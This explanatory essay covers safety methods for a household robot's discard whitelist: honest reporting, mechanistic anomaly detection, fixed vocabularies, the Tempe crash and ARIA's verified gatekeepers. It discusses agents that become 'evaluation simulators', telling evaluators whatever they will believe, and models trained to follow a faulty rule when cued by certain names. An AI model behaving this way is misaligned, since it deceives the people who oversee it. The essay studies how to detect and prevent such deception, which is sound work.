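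An answer is truthful if it matches Y, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee follows them, his call is honest but not truthful. Under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information.

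This definition of honesty is too permissive for a whitelist. If the model gives "empty" a probability of 0.51, the honest answer is "empty", but an entry that lets the robot discard the box might require a probability of 0.9. Friedl and colleagues chose to study plain assertions, and point out that scoring rules for eliciting probabilities already exist. Those rules require the true outcome, which is unknown if nobody opens the box.

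Their theorems concern robustly capable agents, which earn the highest possible expected reward under every condition in some range. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator will believe. The householder's mistakes about the four cans of paint thinner are of this kind if the robot can recognise both the cans and the householder's habit of taking them for soup tins.

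The main theorem covers the more hopeful situation in which she makes no mistakes in training. It assumes that

- the reward follows the evaluator's best guess;
- her guesses are always right under the training conditions;
- they are sometimes wrong under some other condition;
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions, so that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

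Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an agent that tries to answer truthfully with one that tries to match the evaluator. Both give the same answers in training, so both earn full reward. Their answers differ outside training, and a strategy that favors neither agent might have produced either one.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. The theorem doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong, and it doesn't rule out that training usually produces honest reporters. Developers can use it to identify what they would have to change, or find evidence against, before claiming a guarantee.

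The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them, which leaves out a large part of the whitelist problem. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the variable in the question. The theorem therefore covers "Is this box empty?" when the robot's model has a variable for emptiness, but not "Is this packaging?" when the model no longer has a variable for packaging. Relaxing these assumptions is unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee.

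The assumptions suggest several solutions. Developers could improve the evaluator until her mistakes no longer matter, for instance by having her open a random sample of boxes from every room, not just the hall. If she were right under every condition, matching her answers would mean giving true ones. Nobody can make her right under every possible condition, but a manufacturer might come close for the contents of boxes.

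They could also look for a training strategy that favours direct translation over simulating a person. A penalty on complexity would do this if direct translation were simpler for a network to learn. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways of steering training towards honest reporters and concluded that each could still fail in the worst case.

The most promising approach is probably feedback based on what happens inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues list as future work. An engineer could use the swap test for this, changing the part of the activity that represents the box's contents while leaving the predicted picture alone. The answer should change if the reporter is a direct translator and stay the same if it relies only on the picture. But the engineer would first have to find the part that represents the contents, and an overly flexible map could mislead her.

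### Flagging verdicts with an unusual cause

An engineer may be able to catch some bad verdicts without training an honest reporter. In mechanistic anomaly detection, she records a network's internal activity on cases she trusts and flags later cases where the activity is unusual. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one on the pedestal. If it shows one because of a fake, the prediction looks normal, but the computation that produced it may be unusual. For a whitelist, she would aim to flag any object that passes as packaging for an unusual reason.

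A common measure of unusualness is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new activity, μ is the average over the trusted cases, and Σ describes how much those cases vary in each direction. Suppose approved cartons average (4, 0), with a typical spread of 1 in the first number and 0.1 in the second, and the two vary independently. An object at (6, 0) is 2 away by this measure, while one at (4, 1) is 10 away, although it is closer in a straight line.

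Unlike the simple distance rule, this distance doesn't depend on the scale of the coordinates. It also doesn't change when retraining rotates the space, provided the engineer recalculates μ and Σ from the same trusted pictures. But two hundred pictures can vary in at most 199 directions, and a real network has thousands, so she has to either ignore the remaining directions or guess how much variation in them is normal.

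Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this on two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, which included Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types. The table gives the AUC for telling the two types apart, where 0.5 again means guessing.

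| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic but often no better than guessing on the other tasks. In the populations task, the correct answers shifted from nearly all "true" on easy questions to nearly all "false" on hard ones, which could confuse any detector. On some other tasks, Llama never learned to use the faulty rule properly, so there was little to detect. But it did learn to use the rule on the sentiment task, and the detectors still did poorly.

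The best-detector columns overstate likely performance, because nobody would know in advance which detector to pick. The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama over all the tasks. A detector with an AUC of 0.816 that flagged 1 per cent of normal cases would catch only about 15 per cent of anomalous ones, assuming both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width.

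The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer as on the others. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.828 when the correct method and the faulty rule agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed, so it was responding to something other than a wrong answer. This is encouraging for a whitelist, because such a check could warn the householder that an interpreter had started to rely on a bad reason before that reason led to a false admission.

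However, the detectors may have responded partly to the names. Detection was easier on almost every task when each type had only a single name, which suggests that the detectors were using the name to tell cases apart. Detectors also averaged 0.878 on modular addition with Mistral, even though that model hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two types of name. Similarly, a detector used in a house could flag every object in the garage because the trusted cases all came from the hall.

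Using several detectors at once has limited benefit. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of autoencoder features that no trusted case had activated. Detectors based on how much each internal part contributes to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the others didn't improve performance.

Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe, in the spirit of ELK, to separate correct statements from common misconceptions, then tested whether it could detect when a model was using the faulty rule. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, and on multiplication it scored 0.497, no better than guessing. A similar probe had worked much better in earlier research on models trained to misbehave on cue. The result shows that a probe for falsehood in one setting may not detect it in another. It doesn't show that the models lacked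 a representation of the right answer, since a model following a faulty rule needn't represent its output as a misconception.

Both models are far weaker than those of 2026. The detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of the two, although earlier work had found anomalies easier to detect in larger models. Johnston and colleagues don't know whether detectors generally do worse as models become more capable. They suggest the method may already be useful where the stakes are low.

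The robot could treat a flag as a reason to leave an object alone and ask, but it shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as permission. The engineer also has to choose the trusted cases carefully. If they still include the four cans of paint thinner, the activity a can produces will look more normal, and the detector will be less likely to flag the next can.

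## Keeping the list in a fixed, human-written vocabulary

A detector that flags unusual activity still depends on the network, so the manufacturer has to recalculate it after every retraining. The manufacturer could instead write the list only in terms that people have defined and that training can't alter. Unlike the agent that believed only in atoms, the robot could still learn to represent the kitchen in any way.

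The interpreter then consists of a mapping g, which translates the model's description m(x) of an object x into the fixed vocabulary, and a human-written rule R, which gives the verdict. The robot may discard x when R(g(m(x))) is "yes". Suppose the vocabulary covers material, weight, contents and location, and R permits discarding anything that is "cardboard, under 300 grams, empty and in the hall". Updating the model cannot change R or the meaning of "300 grams", but g must change when m does, or it will misread the new model's descriptions. If g is a network that judges from a picture whether a box is empty, it can misjudge "empty" in all the ways a learned interpreter could misjudge "packaging". The strategy therefore helps only if g is more stable, or easier to check, than a learned interpreter for "packaging".

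### Sensor readings and commands

The simplest mapping uses the readings of an instrument. In his reply to Armstrong, Holtman recommended that a reward function refer only to symbols that every improved model will keep, which he would limit to possible readings of the agent's physical sensors and commands to its motors. The same restriction works for a whitelist. An entry might let the gripper open over the bin only if the scale in the arm reads under 300 grams and the joint angles show that the arm picked the object up in the hall.

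Retraining can't invalidate this entry, because the scale gives the same number whatever the network has learned. Errors are also easy to find. If the robot predicts that a box will weigh 180 grams and the scale reads 640, the error is clear without asking the householder. No instrument can measure whether something is packaging, so a wrong prediction about that category is harder to catch.

However, the entry leaves out why weight mattered. It excludes a full jar of jam but admits a thin box of ten letters. The manufacturer could add a solvent sensor to catch the cans of paint thinner, but each sensor, like each negative example, covers only one hazard. A planner that searches for ways to satisfy the rule may also find some that the rule's writers never intended, such as resting one end of a heavy box on a table so that the scale carries only half the weight. The vault had the same weakness,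 because the footage could look right after the diamond was gone.

Sensor-level rules work much better when the harm depends directly on a physical quantity. If the gripper can't squeeze with more than 10 newtons, it is unlikely to crush a hand or a sleeping cat, whether or not the robot recognises either. This makes such rules more useful as protective conditions than as permissions. They still need maintenance. If a technician fits a new scale that reports ounces, a limit of 300 now means 300 ounces, about 8.5 kilograms, even though nobody has edited the rule.

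### A written list of driving conditions

Makers of automated vehicles use terms closer to ordinary language. An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which an automated driving system should be able to drive safely, so it is in effect a whitelist of circumstances. *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for writing ODDs, arranges the terms in a hierarchy under scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rain and lighting) and dynamic elements (which include other traffic). An ODD can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another. Its boundaries should be objective, so "light rain" needs a definition, such as "rainfall below 5 millimetres an hour".

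Retraining the car's network doesn't change what a millimetre of rain is. Regulators and insurers can read the list, and testers can use it to choose which situations to test. But the car still has to estimate how hard it is raining, perhaps from its cameras, and the standard doesn't cover requirements for monitoring the listed conditions.

ISO also accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen where a vehicle drives, so it wants vehicles to carry out a fallback manoeuvre when they leave their domain. This works only if the vehicle can detect that it has left, and it doesn't help with dangers that arise inside the domain. The US National Transportation Safety Board told a Senate committee that a system with a limited domain is still responsible for avoiding hazards within it.

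### The Tempe crash

The committee heard this in connection with a crash on 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had limited testing there to mapped routes and a top speed of 45 miles per hour, and had ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the route limit, while the human operator had to watch the weather. According to figures in the NTSB's crash report, the car was within all these limits. It was going just under 45 miles per hour on a dry, lit street, on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times.

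Within this domain, the driving system used another fixed vocabulary to sort objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path by combining a typical goal for its class, such as following its lane, with the object's earlier positions. But it discarded those positions whenever the object's class changed. The system assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as standing still.

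| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
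| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, and the system tracked her until the impact. But each time the system changed her label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. When a label lasted long enough for the system to use her recent positions, it also assumed she was trying to follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

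The vocabulary included "pedestrian", but the NTSB explains that the system never classified her as one because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for people who do that. The system's use of the word had come to depend on where pedestrians usually cross, much as a household robot might apply "packaging" to things in the hall.

The mistake used up the time in which the car could have stopped. Uber's system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how fast braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. When the system finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car had little more than 20 metres left. The system then delayed its response for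 a second in case of a false alarm. Since it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Misclassification and the operator's inattention both helped cause the crash. The operator was there to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down, and her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

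The car's Volvo emergency braking system was switched off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. It also had to recognise a pedestrian, but Volvo had built it separately. The result supports letting either of two independent interpreters stop a machine when people are at risk.

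After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's history when the classification changes. The household robot needs to do the same. If the householder points at a box and says "keep this", the robot should attach the instruction to that particular box, not to the label "storage box", because the instruction would then be lost if the label changed to "packaging". The robot should also stop when it can't classify something. In Tempe, the system treated an object classified as "other" as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

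### A separate world model that people can audit

Four classes are too few to describe most of what matters to safety. A richer option is to write a model of the relevant part of the world in terms people can read, keep it separate from the AI system's own model, and check the system's behaviour against it. A programme run by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is based on this idea. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original design in *Safeguarded AI*, arguing that rules about a system's inputs and outputs can define some useful properties but not physical safety, which requires rules that refer to what happens in the world. The same argument applies to a whitelist that mentions only sensor readings and commands.

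His design works as follows:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the surroundings in which the system will work, and teams of people audit it.
2. They use the model's terms to write a specification. One example is an upper limit on the probability that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model, and a simple program, which people have verified separately, checks the proof.
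4. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If the main controller fails verification, a backup takes over, which performs less well but satisfies the specification in more situations.

Dalrymple calls the safeguard a gatekeeper because it keeps the AI system within the agreed limits. He was also exploring methods that estimate the probability of harm without a full proof.

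For the household robot, the audited model might represent containers, substances and bins. The specification could require that no more than one discard in 10,000 puts solvent in the household bin. When the manufacturer replaces the robot's network, the specification stays the same, and nobody has to find the concept "solvent" inside the new network. The gatekeeper does need a new proof about the new network's behaviour. A proof would also cover every case the model allows, whereas a test set can show only that errors are probably rare.

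The vocabulary can still grow. Dalrymple didn't think people could list every kind of thing in the world in advance. The programme instead aims for a language in which experts can write many different models, much as differential equations can describe many different physical systems. The programme also includes version control for the models.

If somebody later adds neutrons to a model of carbon, an old entry can still split, as it would in a learned model. But the change is an edit to a document, which people can review before it takes effect. This seems to be the strongest argument for the approach, because a shift in a network's categories leaves no such edit to review.

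The model still needs a way to identify real objects in the house. In the model, a can either holds solvent or doesn't, but in the house a network has to decide which from camera images. Nobody can prove that the network will recognise every can of paint thinner, because nobody has a mathematical definition of all the images such cans produce. Freezing the network would stop its mapping from images to categories from changing, but it would still miss any cans it already misses.

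The experts can include the network's error rate in the model, but they have to estimate that rate from tests. Suppose the proof guarantees that at most one discard in 10,000 goes wrong when the network classifies everything correctly. If 2 per cent of the items the network considers are solvent cans, and it mistakes one can in 100 for a soup tin, about two items in 10,000 are cans that get past it, which is twice the risk the proof allowed for.

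### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA has since narrowed the programme, cancelling the work on machine learning and moving its £18 million to tools for writing models and checking proofs. In a revised thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the abilities the cancelled work was meant to develop to arrive soon without it.

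According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped its planned second call for physical applications but let the first round of projects finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. In September 2026, ARIA opened a further call for security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists robots in human environments as a possible use, but the programme will turn to physical systems only as its tools mature.

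ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the threat is urgent and software gives faster feedback. Software also suits a fixed vocabulary. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory is about numbers the computer stores, so no neural network has to recognise them in a picture.

Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can protect the software in a physical machine, but it doesn't show whether the machine can recognise a person or a can. Even in software, proofs don't fully capture terms that refer to people. A proof about "authorised users", for example, covers anybody who holds the right key.

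### Objections to verified world models

Dalrymple designed the original programme partly to answer its sceptics. In his summary, some claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He hoped to show otherwise by building tools that let experts refine models of the systems they know. He also preferred applications in which the science is well understood, the relevant facts are measurable, and small initial differences don't make the outcome unpredictable.

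"No solvent in the household bin" comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. "Nothing the householder would want to keep" doesn't, because no science of packaging can determine what one person wants to keep. The objection therefore seems weak for physical hazards but strong for personal exceptions.

Other sceptics doubt that verified systems could compete with ordinary ones, or that anybody would use them if they could. The programme planned to respond with a learned controller that outperformed unverified ones in simulation, and then with a real deployment. ARIA changed course before completing either demonstration for a physical system. It cited the pace of AI, not a failed experiment, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the method doesn't work, but it leaves these doubts unanswered.

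A proof is also only as good as its specification and assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that more trust rests on these as AI systems take over the search for proofs. If an AI assistant writes a model of 50,000 lines, its auditors may approve it as carelessly as a householder who is tired of questions. Ammann's response is to build tools that show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool could prompt the householder to confirm that she means to permit discarding a watchmaker's presentation case, but only if the model distinguishes presentation cases from other boxes.

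Ammann also asks how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system in front of them. If the manufacturer had replaced the robot's network since last month, a valid proof about the old network would give no protection.

The monitor gives some protection against a faulty model. It could detect a weight that no object in the model would have, and hand control to the backup. It would probably miss paint thinner poured into a soup tin, because the picture and the weight would both fit the model. Holtman told Armstrong that measures of uncertainty are very good at suppressing many kinds of failure, but that anyone who expects them to catch every bad situation will be disappointed. In Tempe, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.
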